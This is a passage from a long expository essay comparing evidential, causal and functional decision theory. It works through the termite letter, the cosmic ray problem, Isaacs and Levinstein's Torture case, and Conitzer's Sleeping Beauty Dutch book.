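In these two lines, refusing is better by $1,000 whatever t is, and t is the same in both because termites don't depend on the output of anyone's decision procedure. The first line slightly overstates the cost of paying, because an infallible predictor never sends a letter to a payer whose house has termites. That payer loses $1,000,000, not $1,001,000. If t is 1%, the expected value of paying is therefore −$10,990 rather than −$11,000, which is still worse than −$10,000 for refusing.

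CDT and FDT disagree about what would have happened if an owner who refused, and has termites, had paid. According to CDT, she would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000. The letter would then have been false, although the predictor is honest and never wrong. According to FDT, she wouldn't have received the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares think that CDT agents are right to refuse but imagine the alternative badly, and that the same mistake costs them the million in Newcomb's problem.

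FDT gives this result only because the agent doesn't hold the letter fixed. Suppose an agent set its procedure's output to "pay" and then conditioned on having received the letter. The letter is a common effect of that output and the termites, so the correlation between them would return, and the agent would pay. Treating observations as inputs to the procedure matters as much here as it does with the transparent boxes.

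Levinstein and Soares consider the case fatal to EDT, though they expect some readers to feel tempted to pay. They say EDT treats spurious correlations as relevant to a decision, while CDT treats some relevant correlations as spurious. They also argue that even when EDT agrees with FDT about a problem with an accurate predictor, only FDT gets the answer for the right reasons.

### Paying anyway

An evidentialist could accept that the owner should pay. Among people who receive the letter, payers lose $1,102 on average and refusers lose $500,000, even with a predictor who is sometimes wrong. This comparison might also persuade anyone who was persuaded to one-box because one-boxers end up rich.

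But the predictor chooses who gets a letter, and she chooses differently for payers and refusers. Nearly all the payers who get letters have sound houses because she rarely writes to payers whose houses are unsound. Among letter recipients whose houses are in the same condition, payers end up $1,000 worse off than refusers.

That comparison won't persuade a committed one-boxer. Two-boxers also get $1,000 more than one-boxers whose boxes have the same contents, and one-boxers don't think this matters. But one-boxers as a group end up much richer in Newcomb's problem, while payers as a group end up $980 poorer on average here, counting those who never get a letter. Someone who one-boxes because one-boxers end up richer can therefore consistently refuse to pay the predictor. An EDT agent can't, because it has conditioned on the letter and considers only people who received one.

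### Choosing before the letter comes

A better evidential reply is that an EDT agent would refuse if it chose its policy in advance. Before the letter arrives, the owner's policy is not correlated with termites. The expected loss is $10,990 if the policy is to pay and $10,000 if it is to refuse, so EDT recommends refusing. In Evidential Blackmail, the expected losses are $100.2 million and $0.6 million, so an EDT agent that foresaw the researcher's message would pay up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refuse.

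The forum post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* calls an EDT agent that selects policies "updateless" and one that conditions on everything it knows "updateful". Only the updateful agent pays the blackmailer, and it is also the only one that chooses wrongly with the transparent boxes.

Policy selection works here because the policy happens to be independent of the termites. But suppose people who would pay tend to live in newer houses, so that only 0.5% of them have termites, compared with 1% of people who would refuse. The expected loss given a policy of paying is then 0.005 × $1,000,000 + 0.995 × $1,000 = $5,995, against $10,000 for refusing. An updateless EDT agent now pays, although its policy still has no effect on termites. Choosing a policy before seeing the letter removes the correlation that the letter creates, but the correlation between being someone who would pay and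 having a newer house remains.

The evidentialist can reply that an owner knows how old her house is, and that once she takes this into account, her policy gives her no further evidence. This is the tickle defence again, and in this example it seems right. But the evidentialist then needs two separate repairs, and has to hope that every correlation is covered by at least one of them.

An objection to FDT also applies to policy selection. In the forum exchange *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critic holds that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A reply says the critic is trying to win by definition. The objection has less force against refusing to pay for termite news than against refusing real blackmail, because CDT also recommends against paying for the news, without appealing to dispositions.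 It is awkward mainly for evidentialists, who can reach that answer only by evaluating a disposition.

### An agent that might be the prediction

Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, also considers whether the agent might be part of the prediction. Treutlein says that if the predictor uses a simulation, the agent's uncertainty about whether it is real makes its reasoning "more updateless". A simulated owner sees the letter whether or not the real house has termites, so seeing the letter no longer guarantees that the predictor sent one.

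This may still not be enough to make an EDT agent refuse. Suppose an infallible predictor always runs one simulation, the chance of termites is 1%, and the real and simulated owners both care only about the real house. If the owner would pay, one person sees the letter when there are termites (the simulated owner), and two people see it when there are none. If she would refuse, these numbers are reversed. Her conclusion depends on how she counts:

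- She might count each possible world once, as long as someone in it sees the letter. The probability of termites is then 1% whatever she does, and she refuses.
- She might give more weight to worlds in which more people see the letter. The probability is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. The difference is worth about $14,800 to her, so she pays.

The second way of counting follows from the self-indication assumption, so Treutlein's suggestion helps only an EDT agent that rejects this assumption.

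### Losing money under CDT

Evidentialists can also point out that CDT agents sometimes give money away. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a single choice in which following CDT loses money in expectation. They then extend it into a Dutch book, a series of choices that together guarantee a loss. If this is right, a causal decision theorist can't reject EDT merely because someone could exploit EDT agents. But the result gives the homeowner no reason to pay, because whether she has termites still doesn't depend on her decision.

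### A proof instead of a letter

Policy selection is most convincing when the agent could have considered its policy before the letter came. The forum post *Operationalizing FDT* describes a version, logical XOR blackmail, in which the agent had no such opportunity. Very early in life, before it has heard of updateless reasoning, the agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. It also finds that its survival doesn't depend causally or logically on burning the money. An EDT agent burns the $10, because it is certain to live if it does and to die soon if it doesn't.

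The post introduces this case while trying to define what it means to suppose that a procedure has a different output. It separates two things an agent might do before conditioning on its decision. It might forget any observations that depend on the decision, such as the hitchhiker's observation that it has reached the city. It might also cut the links that run into the decision from its own causes, as in Pearl's interventions. EDT does neither, and the post's version of FDT does both. The table extends the post's comparison to the termite letter:

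| Before conditioning on its decision, the agent | Pays the driver | Pays for the termite letter | Burns the $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| does neither (EDT) | no | yes | yes |
| forgets observations that depend on the decision | yes | no | yes |
| cuts the links into the decision | no | yes | no |
| does both (FDT) | yes | no | no |

Forgetting is enough to deal with the termite letter, because the correlation didn't exist until the letter arrived, but it isn't enough to deal with the proof. If burning the money doesn't influence whether the agent dies, the proof presumably describes a link from whatever will kill the agent to its decision, or from something that determines both. The agent has to cut that link to ignore the proof. So despite its name, logical XOR blackmail is more like the smoking lesion than the termite letter.

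One response in the post is to reject the case. A letter from a trustworthy predictor could make an agent believe that exactly one of two things will happen. But the post argues that neither EDT nor FDT agents should update on observations, because decisions under either theory already account for what many copies of the agent do, and updating under the self-indication assumption would count those copies a second time. Without updating on the letter, the agent would have to deduce the statement by logic alone, and it is hard to see how it could if burning the money had no influence on dying. The post also gives a reason not to dismiss the case, since our judgements about what is correct arguably shouldn't depend on whether a scenario we can conceive of is impossible.

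Another response extends policy selection from observations to proofs. The agent keeps its $10 because it would have committed to doing so had it considered the question before finding the proof. Since it didn't, it has to work out what it would have chosen without knowing something it has now proved. This is harder than ignoring a letter, because the agent can consistently suppose that the letter didn't come, but not that a proved theorem is false.

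The post also allows that someone with strong evidential intuitions might burn the money, and its author is unsure whether to agree with them. The remaining response is that burning $10 doesn't keep the agent alive. This is closest to what most people would say about the termites, and it doesn't mention policies or earlier states of knowledge. The post holds that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason". An updateless EDT agent that refuses to pay when it gets the termite letter still fails that standard, because it refuses on the grounds that payers lose more on average, when the obvious reason is that paying does nothing about termites.

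A commenter sees a tension between this standard and the post's method. If reasons are what matter, the commenter says, we should ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences instead of checking whether each theory's answers match our intuitions about cases.

An FDT agent can keep the $10 only if it knows which way the connection runs. The proof doesn't supply that information, because it establishes only that exactly one of two things will happen, and that would be equally true if burning the money saved the agent's life.

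## The cosmic ray problem: when the agent's expectations about itself create the correlation

An EDT agent's expectations about its own actions can mislead it, just as outside news like the termite letter can. Suppose an agent can take either $1 or $100, and is certain that it will take the $1. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT then can't evaluate taking the $100, because the agent gives that action a probability of zero. Only taking the $1 has an expected utility, so the agent takes the $1.

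This kind of certainty can arise more easily than it seems. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent with a sufficiently accurate description of its environment, including itself. The description implies what the agent will do, so every other act has probability zero, however good it would have been. (Theories that judge an act by what the agent can prove would follow from it have a similar problem, since assuming an act the agent provably won't take leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows.) Even Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, a sequel to a post arguing for EDT, counts the problem of conditioning on impossible events as an important argument for CDT.

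The usual defence is that nobody should be completely certain what they will do, because a cosmic ray might strike the agent's brain and make it take the $100. The act then has a small positive probability, so EDT can give it a value. Yudkowsky and Soares designed the cosmic ray problem to show that this value can be badly wrong.

### Rays and check-ups

The agent again chooses between $1 and $100. With a tiny probability e, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If it learns that this has happened, it has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

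Suppose the agent is sure that it will choose the $1. It infers that it would take the $100 only if a ray struck it, and that it would then lose $900 overall, so it takes the $1. Its inference is correct, because it does take the $100 only when a ray strikes, and it does then lose $900.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent "almost always" takes $1, but the result depends on how close to always this is. Let p be the probability the agent gives, before deciding, to intending to take the $100, and assume that rays strike independently of intentions. The agent can end up taking the $100 in two ways:

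- It intends to, and no ray strikes: p(1 − e)
- It intends to take $1, and a ray strikes: (1 − p)e

The chance of a ray given that it takes the $100 is therefore

P(ray | $100) = (1 − p)e / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e],

and by the same reasoning

P(ray | $1) = pe / [(1 − p)(1 − e) + pe].

EDT values the two acts at $100 − $1,000 × P(ray | $100) and $1 − $1,000 × P(ray | $1). It recommends the $1 when the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.099. If p and e are both small, the second is practically zero and the first is about e/(p + e), so the condition becomes

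e/(p + e) > 0.099, or p < 9.1e.

For a ray with a one in a million chance of striking, the values are:

| Probability of intending to take $100 | Chance of a ray, given that it takes $100 | EDT's value for taking $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −$900 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | −$400 |
| 9.1 in a million | 9.9% | $1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $90 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | $99.90 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.0001% | $100 |

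Taking $1 is worth $1 in every row, to within about a tenth of a cent.

An EDT agent can therefore have either of two self-confirming expectations. If p is close to 0, the agent takes the $1, as it expected. If p is close to 1, taking the $1 would indicate a ray and be worth about −$999, so the agent takes the $100, again as it expected. The agent's beliefs are accurate in both cases, but it ends up $99 richer in the second.

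### How sure the agent has to be

If an agent is 99.9% sure it will take the $1, EDT still correctly recommends the $100. With the same ray, the agent has a 0.1% chance of having been hit if it takes the $100, so EDT values that act at $99. EDT recommends the $1 only if the agent considers a deliberate choice of $100 less than about nine times as likely as a ray.

The number nine is the cost of the check-up divided by the $99 difference between the prizes, minus one. If the check-up cost $1,000,000, the threshold would be about 10,100e, as long as that is small. With e at one in a million, the threshold would be about 1%, so an EDT agent more than about 99% sure of taking the $1 would take it. If the check-up cost $99 or less, no expectation could make an EDT agent take the $1.

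The example shows that an EDT agent with accurate beliefs can make an obviously bad choice, even without a predictor or an unusual disease. It doesn't show that EDT agents would often turn down $100.

The tickle defence does not help here. At p = 1/2, the chance of a ray is e whichever sum the agent takes, so there is no correlation. The correlation appears as the agent becomes able to predict itself. Self-knowledge could remove the misleading correlation in the smoking lesion, but here it creates one.

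### Why CDT and FDT take the $100

A CDT agent intervenes on its act, which removes the arrow from the ray to the act and leaves the chance of a ray at e:

- Take $100: $100 − $1,000e
- Take $1: $1 − $1,000e

An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its procedure, which a ray may then reverse:

- Output "$100": (1 − e) × $100 + e × ($1 − $1,000) = $100 − $1,099e
- Output "$1": (1 − e) × $1 + e × ($100 − $1,000) = $1 − $901e

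Taking the $100 is better by $99 under CDT and by $99 − $198e under FDT, which is positive as long as the probability of a ray is below one half. These values don't depend on p, and they are defined even when p is zero, because an agent can suppose an intervention that it is certain won't happen.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine telling CDT and FDT agents that, by coincidence, they take the $100 only when a ray hits them. These agents would ignore the warning and take the $100, proving the warning false, whereas an EDT agent that fully believed it would make it true.

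### Joyce's complaint

James Joyce objects to letting an agent's belief about how likely it is to perform an act affect whether it judges the act advisable. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes him as saying that reasoning of the form "I am likely (unlikely) to A, so I should A" is always fallacious. Joyce would let agents assign probabilities to their own acts, but would keep those probabilities out of the calculation of any act's expected utility.

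EDT lets the agent's habits count as reasons for acting. If we raise p from eight in a million to ten in a million and change nothing else, EDT's advice changes from taking $1 to taking $100. An evidentialist could reply that the agent is only using its habits to work out whether a ray has struck, not treating them as a reason for acting. But the check-up costs the same whichever sum the agent takes, and neither choice makes a ray less likely.

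CDT isn't entirely free of this dependence, as Joyce's own treatment of a case from Andy Egan shows. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009), someone must decide whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and refraining is worth 0. Three in ten people have a lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they would miss. The lesion also gives many of them the nerve to shoot, so 70% of them do, compared with 10% of everyone else.

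At first, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4 under CDT. If the agent then expects to shoot, its chance of having the lesion rises to 75% and shooting is worth −5. If it expects to refrain, the chance falls to 12.5% and shooting is worth 7.5. Whichever act it expects to choose, the other looks better. Joyce thinks the agent shouldn't act until its beliefs have settled, which happens when the lesion has a probability of one half and the two acts are equally good.

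The agent's expectations about itself matter here because they are evidence about what shooting would cause, whereas in the cosmic ray problem they are not evidence about what taking the $100 would cause. A causal decision theorist can still object to EDT's dependence on p, but not on the grounds that such expectations are never relevant.

### No probabilities for acts

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, wants to remove p altogether and holds that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration, because the agent will choose the act it likes best. We also could not measure such probabilities in the usual way, by offering bets. If someone offers you enough money to bet that you will raise your arm, you will take the bet and raise it, whatever the odds.

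Spohn adds that a model without probabilities for acts also can't have an unconditional probability for any event whose probability varies with the act. Otherwise, someone could calculate the probabilities of the acts from the event's overall probability and its probability given each act. The chance of a ray is fixed at e, so on Spohn's principle it must also be e given either act. Taking the $100 is then better by $99.

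This solves the problem, but evidentialists may not like what it implies about Newcomb's problem. An agent might know how often the predictor fills box B, just as it knows how often rays strike. If it uses that frequency as an unconditional probability, it has to treat the contents as independent of its choice, and will take both boxes. To keep one-boxing, an evidentialist would have to let the agent have an unconditional probability for a ray but not for a full box. The obvious justification is that the predictor responds to how the agent decides and the ray doesn't, but EDT leaves out that distinction.

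Liu and Price think the dispute about probabilities for acts is largely verbal. Joyce treats a half-formed intention as a kind of belief about what one will do, while writers in the tradition of Frank Ramsey, who defined degrees of belief by betting behaviour, don't call it a belief. Both sides can accept what Joyce calls evidential autonomy, which says a deliberating agent may ignore evidence about what it is likely to do.

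An agent that has always taken the $1 can therefore disregard its record and expect to take the $100. But it may equally expect to take the $1, and that belief would also be self-fulfilling. In Joyce's model of deliberation, the agent becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently looks better. If we use EDT's values in that model, an agent that starts with p above 9.1e moves towards the $100, and one that starts below that moves towards the $1.

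### Judging the decision instead of the act

Jeffrey's ratifiability test doesn't rule out the $1:

| The agent has decided on | EDT's value for taking $100 | EDT's value for taking $1 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | −$999 |
| $1 | −$900 | $1 |

Both choices pass. If the agent did the opposite of what it decided, that would show that a ray had hit it, so its slips are evidence, as they were in van Fraassen's example of the two prisoners.

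Joyce defines a causal version of the test, which compares the acts' causal expected utilities given what the agent has decided. Supposing that the agent has chosen the $1 may change the probability of a ray, but that probability is then the same for both acts. The $100 is therefore still $99 better, and only it passes the test. The causal test gives the right answer because it uses CDT's rule, so an evidentialist can't adopt it without giving up EDT.

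A more promising repair is to condition on decisions instead of acts. The expected value is $100 − $1,099e given a decision to take the $100, and $1 − $901e given a decision to take the $1. These match FDT's figures and hold for every p between 0 and 1. But an agent certain that it will decide to take the $1 still can't evaluate a decision to take the $100. The ray could also strike earlier and reverse the decision itself. The original derivation would then apply with "decides" in place of "takes", and EDT would again favor the $1 for a sufficiently small p.

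### Experimenting

An EDT agent could instead keep p from getting too small by occasionally choosing at random. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, doing this once in 50,000 choices would be enough. Half of those random choices would be for the $100, so p would be at least ten in a million. EDT would then value taking the $100 at about $9 and recommend it. Once the agent expected to follow that advice, p would rise close to 1.

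Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory to rescue EDT by adding uncertainty about what the agent will do. They think the misleading correlations are the real problem and undefined probabilities are only one symptom. The cosmic ray problem supports this view. If the agent can see that it isn't experimenting this time, it will condition on that fact, and a deliberate choice of $100 may again seem less likely than a ray. And if the agent had to pay for the check-up whenever it took the $100 at random, these random choices would affect the calculation as rays do, and would give it no reason to take the $100 on purpose.

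### Would a sensible agent expect to take $1?

The simplest reply is that no sensible agent would start out almost certain that it would take $1 instead of $100. The derivation mostly supports this. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, an EDT agent will take the $100 as long as it starts out thinking the chance that it will deliberately do so is above about nine in a million. It would also be hard to trick. Suppose someone warns an agent that it will take the $100 only if a ray hits it, and the agent thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the warning is wrong and that it will choose the $100 deliberately. It still values taking the $100 at about $99, so it takes it.

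But an evidentialist can't easily explain why it isn't sensible for the agent to expect to take the $1. The expectation is coherent, and it turns out to be true. The agent can't rule it out by reflecting that it follows EDT, because EDT's recommendation depends on p. Most of us would say that the agent should expect to take the $100 because $100 is obviously the better choice, whatever the agent expects. A CDT or FDT agent can reason this way, but an EDT agent can't, because under EDT the $100 is better only if the agent already thinks it might choose it.

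## The rigged signal light: paying to weaken bad evidence

An EDT agent turns down the $100 in the cosmic ray problem only if it starts out nearly certain that it will do so. In 2024 Isaacs and Levinstein published a case, which they call Torture, where an EDT agent wastes money even though it has ordinary beliefs about itself and there is no outside predictor.

Kidnappers toss a fair coin without showing it to their captive, John. They will release him unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they keep him in a cell for two rounds, and in each round a light flashes red or green. The light has a 90% chance of flashing red if the coin landed tails, and a 90% chance of flashing green if it landed heads. John can pay $1 to rig the light only if he sees red. Paying in round 1 guarantees a red light in round 2, and paying in round 2 has no effect. The kidnappers erase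 his memory between rounds, and John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

John now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. Paying can't change how the coin landed, but under EDT he should pay.

### Diluting the bad news

Imagine 200 captives, half of whose coins landed tails. They see these numbers of red lights:

| | Nobody pays | Everyone pays |
|---|---|---|
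| Tails, round 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Tails, round 2 | 90 | 99 |
| Heads, round 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Heads, round 2 | 10 | 19 |
| All red lights | 200 | 218 |
| Share that follow tails | 90% | 86.7% |

The 99 in the second column consists of 90 lights that captives rigged and 9 red lights among the 10 captives who saw green first. The 19 consists of 10 rigged lights and 9 unrigged ones.

If John counts each sighting of red equally, his chance of torture is 180/200, or 90%, if he refuses and 189/218, or about 86.7%, if he pays. If torture is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the difference is worth about $33,000 to him. An EDT agent would pay about $17,000 each time, even allowing for the likelihood that it pays twice.

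Paying adds 18 red lights, nine after tails and nine after heads. These extra lights are no evidence about the coin, so they make red a weaker sign of tails. Green also becomes better news, because the chance of torture after a green light is 10% if nobody pays and 6% if everyone does. Payers get better news whichever colour they see, but half of them still face torture, because they see red more often.

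The argument doesn't require John to count sightings in exactly this way. If he pays, the two lights are either both red or green followed by red. When both are red, the second adds no evidence to the first, and the chance of torture is 90%. When green comes first, the evidence from the lights cancels out and the chance is 50%. So as long as John thinks he might be in round 2, paying brings his probability of torture below 90%.

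### Why CDT and FDT refuse

A CDT agent gives tails the same probability whether or not it pays, so it keeps the dollar. An FDT agent treats John's choices in the two rounds as outputs of one procedure. If the output for a red light is "pay", he spends $1.09 on average (218 payments among 200 captives). The chance of tails is one half either way, because the coin doesn't depend on how John makes decisions.

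The only logical dependence here is between John's own choices. His choice now indicates what he does in the other round, which affects how much a red light means, but it has no bearing on the coin.

Isaacs and Levinstein argue that the tickle defence can't help, because John's actual choice matters, not any feeling that precedes it. However well he knows his desires, if he pays now, he also paid at any red light he saw earlier. They accept that a ratifiability test would probably change EDT's advice. Suppose John could slip in one round without slipping in the other. If he has decided to refuse, his chance of torture is 90% even if he pays by mistake. If he has decided to pay, it is 86.7% even if he fails to. Refusing saves a dollar in either case, so only refusing is ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein distrust such tests because they sometimes rule out every act.

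### Lewis's ostrich

Isaacs and Levinstein quote David Lewis's remark that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". They think he was right but relied on the wrong case, Newcomb's problem. Many people accept one-boxing there, and FDT recommends it without managing the news. So does Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the start of its life. To show that EDT is ostrich-like, a critic needs a case where EDT recommends something plainly foolish that the other theories reject.

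Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone who suffers from migraines. A company predicts them and warns her the day before each one. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Even an EDT agent wouldn't buy the false warnings in advance, since she would have just as many migraines. But once a warning arrives, she would be glad to learn that she had bought them. John is in this position, and by paying now he gets evidence that he paid before.

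They also prefer Torture to XOR blackmail, partly because John only has to predict himself and partly because he tampers directly with his own evidence. Unlike the agent in Optional Newcomb, he has no later choice to protect.

One-boxers can't use their usual argument here, since payers face torture as often as refusers do and are $1.09 poorer on average. Lewis had argued in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that nobody could design a version of Newcomb's problem that foreseeably rewards whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. Suppose a predictor announces that she will fill the box only if she expects that choice. If the choice is one-boxing, one-boxers can expect a million, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all. The same contradiction arises if the choice is two-boxing.

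The torture case doesn't refute this argument, because when John sees red, paying still has the better expected outcome according to EDT. Paying looks worse only when we compare outcomes per captive instead of per sighting of the red light. An evidentialist can insist that the comparison per sighting is the relevant one for someone looking at a red light. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that payers have less torture per sighting only because they have foolishly produced extra sightings.

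*Evidential Decision Theory* (Ahmed 2021) defends EDT. Isaacs and Levinstein report that it distinguishes several meanings of "ostrich-like", some of which apply to every standard decision theory and some of which don't apply even to EDT. Ahmed's preferred definition covers only theories that recommend manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because the agent evaluates it using its present beliefs, and taking it isn't evidence that things are going well.

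Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue about the word. John isn't deceiving himself, since 86.7% is the correct figure for a payer who counts sightings. So EDT isn't recommending self-deception here, but that doesn't make the dollar well spent. *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* draws a better distinction in its revised CDT. An agent following that theory welcomes news that its act would improve things and ignores news about how good things already were, which is the only kind John gets by paying.

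### Does a red light mean more than "red at least once"?

Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a weak point in their calculation. John might think he has learned only that red appears in at least one round. Of the 200 captives, 99 whose coins landed tails and 19 whose coins landed heads see red at least once. These numbers are the same whether captives pay or refuse, because a captive can pay only after seeing red. The chance of torture is then 99/118, or about 84%, whatever John does, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

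This reasoning follows from what the philosopher Michael Titelbaum calls the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the principle that only evidence about the world should change John's probabilities for claims about the world. "The coin landed tails" is a claim about what the world is like. "This is round 1" is a claim about John's place in it, which philosophers call a "centred" claim. "The light is red now" is also centred, and all it implies about the world is that the light is red at some point.

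The Relevance Limiting Thesis matters most in the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga popularized in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of the first waking. What probability should she give to heads when she wakes? "Halfers" say 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin. "Thirders" say 1/3, because a third of wakings follow heads if the experiment is repeated many times. Counting sightings of red resembles the thirders' method, while the thesis supports the halfers.

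Isaacs and Levinstein reply that most philosophers reject the thesis and that it has an odd consequence. If each red flash is replaced with the sequence green, red, red, and each green flash with green, green, red, John is certain to see both colours. Under the thesis, no flash could then give him any evidence about the coin, although red is still more common after tails.

They also use a trick of Titelbaum's to change the case so that the thesis no longer matters. A second fair coin decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse, so John never has the same experience twice. Each of 400 captives, half of whose coins landed tails, sees exactly one dim light. If they all refuse to pay, 180 captives facing torture and 20 others see a dim red light, so the chance of torture given a dim red light is 90%. If they all pay for any red light, the numbers are 189 and 29,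 and the chance is 86.7%. Halfers and thirders can agree about these figures.

In the revised case, unlike the original, the argument for paying works only if John takes his choice about a dim light as evidence of what he would do about a bright one. If he paid only for dim red lights, he would never turn a dim light red, and a dim red light would still mean a 90% chance of torture. The improvement comes entirely from his paying for bright ones. Isaacs and Levinstein say he would prefer paying for any red light to a plan that treats bright and dim differently. But someone looking at a dim red light would do better with a plan of paying only for bright ones, which gives the same 86.7% at a lower cost.

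For people who think forgetting is itself irrational, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest giving John a twin, with both twins sure that they choose alike. We could let each twin see one light, without knowing whose came first, and let the first twin rig the second's light. The coin determines what happens to both. Each twin then has the same probabilities as a captive looking at a dim light, and nobody's memory has to be erased.

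### Conitzer's bets

The assumption that John would treat bright and dim lights alike has a parallel in an earlier argument about Sleeping Beauty. The argument began as an objection to halfers. Christopher Hitchcock designed a Dutch book in which a bookmaker sells Beauty these bets:

- On Sunday, she pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 if the coin landed tails.
- At each waking, she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 if it landed heads.

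A halfer thinks each of these bets is fair. But if she buys them all, she gains 10 and loses 15 after heads, and gains 15 and loses 20 after tails, so she loses 5 overall either way.

A halfer who follows EDT avoids the Dutch book by refusing the second bet. On waking, she reasons that if she buys it now, she also buys it at any other waking, which would lose her 20 after tails and gain her 10 after heads. Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are immune to Dutch books when Beauty has the same information at every waking. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing the same way, arguing that CDT is the wrong theory for this problem.

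Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, shows that the escape fails if Beauty's surroundings vary. She now wakes on both days. On Monday the first of two fair coins decides whether her room is white or black. On Tuesday the second coin decides whether the room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Beauty can see the colour but doesn't know the day. The bookmaker offers her two kinds of bet:

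- Bet 1, on Sunday, costs 20 and returns 42 if the second coin came up "grey".
- Bet 2, whenever she wakes in a white or black room, costs 24 and returns 33 if it came up "opposite".

| Second coin | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | gains 22 | loses 24 once | −2 |
| Opposite | loses 20 | gains 9 twice | −2 |

Beauty accepts bet 1 under either theory, because its expected return is 21. Suppose she then wakes in a white room. There are three equally likely possibilities: it is Monday and a grey room will follow, it is Monday and a black room will follow, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. The second coin came up "opposite" in two of the three. A CDT agent values bet 2 at (2/3) × 33 − 24 = −2 and refuses it. An EDT agent takes her choice as evidence that she would choose the same in a black room:

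(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4

She accepts, and does so in a black room as well. She is then certain to lose 2.

Her mistake resembles selection bias. Accepting in a black room would be costly if Monday's room were black and Tuesday's grey. But being in a white room rules out that sequence, so her calculation includes only the black rooms in which the bet wins.

Conitzer takes the point of view of a thirder who follows CDT to explain why the colours matter. From this point of view, a halfer gives too little probability to the outcome with more wakings, and an EDT agent counts the payoff from that outcome more than once. In the original problem these two mistakes cancel exactly. With the colours, even a halfer should give "opposite" a probability of 2/3, which corrects the first mistake but not the second. Brightness has the same effect in John's case, where an evidentialist who accepts the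 Relevance Limiting Thesis refuses to pay until each light looks different.

### Ways out for the evidentialist

Beauty would avoid the loss if she didn't treat her choice in a white room as evidence about what she does in black rooms. Conitzer considers this unreasonable. If you see Kim being kind to someone on her left, you should also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless you know of a difference between the two sides. An evidentialist could imagine a brain scan showing that Beauty uses separate parts of her brain in the two rooms, but we can equally imagine a scan showing that colour has no influence on her choices, and EDT has a problem if it fails in any version of the case. John would have no better reason to treat bright and dim lights as unrelated.

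Beauty also cannot complain that the bookmaker tricked her. He only needs to know the colour of the room, so he could sleep and forget along with her. He could even explain his whole strategy on Sunday.

Causal decision theorists who lose money in similar games have an excuse. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* describes a game in which CDT agents lose $5 while EDT agents gain $5 on average, and argues that it is a Newcomb problem because each CDT agent's partner is another CDT agent. Given what her partner does, a CDT agent would expect to lose $15 by choosing differently. An EDT agent doesn't have this excuse for accepting Conitzer's bets, because accepting bet 2 in a white room costs her 2 on average, whatever she does in a black room. To defend accepting it, she has to deny that she should hold her choice in the black room fixed.

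Conitzer also gives a version without memory loss. Two Beauties, White and Black, bet from a joint account and wake in separate rooms. White wakes only if there is a white room, and Black only if there is a black one. If they are psychological twins who follow EDT, they accept the same bets and lose the same 2. Conitzer is less sure that a joint loss makes two agents irrational. Rational players with different goals can also lose out together in the prisoner's dilemma, but White and Black have the same goal.

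Policy selection would prevent the loss in both cases. On Sunday, a plan to accept bet 2 has an expected value of 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 24 = −3, so an EDT agent choosing a plan then would refuse the bet. If John chose his plan before the first light, his chance of torture would be 50% under either plan, so he would keep his dollar.

Conitzer suggests that an evidentialist could also respond by restricting EDT to correlations with a brain lesion or a predictor's choice. The argument concerns correlations between an agent's own decisions, or those of similar agents, and doesn't seem to apply to these other cases. But Conitzer doubts that anyone can restrict the theory this way coherently, and doing so would remove EDT's reason for cooperating with a twin.

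## Repeated bets and equal opportunities: when evidential agents end up poorer

One-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, and the best-known argument for EDT relies on this. Lewis named the argument after the one-boxers' taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" But agents who pay for termite letters or accept Conitzer's bets end up poorer than agents who refuse. If the argument works, a problem in which EDT agents can expect to end up poorer should count against EDT in the same way.

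### The argument from riches

One version of the argument is that one-boxing has the higher expected return and a rational agent maximises expected return. Wells points out in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019) that "expected return" here means the expectation conditional on the act. That is what EDT maximises, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. If agents face Newcomb's problem every month, those who follow EDT become far richer than those who follow CDT, and evidentialists explain this by saying that EDT gives better advice.

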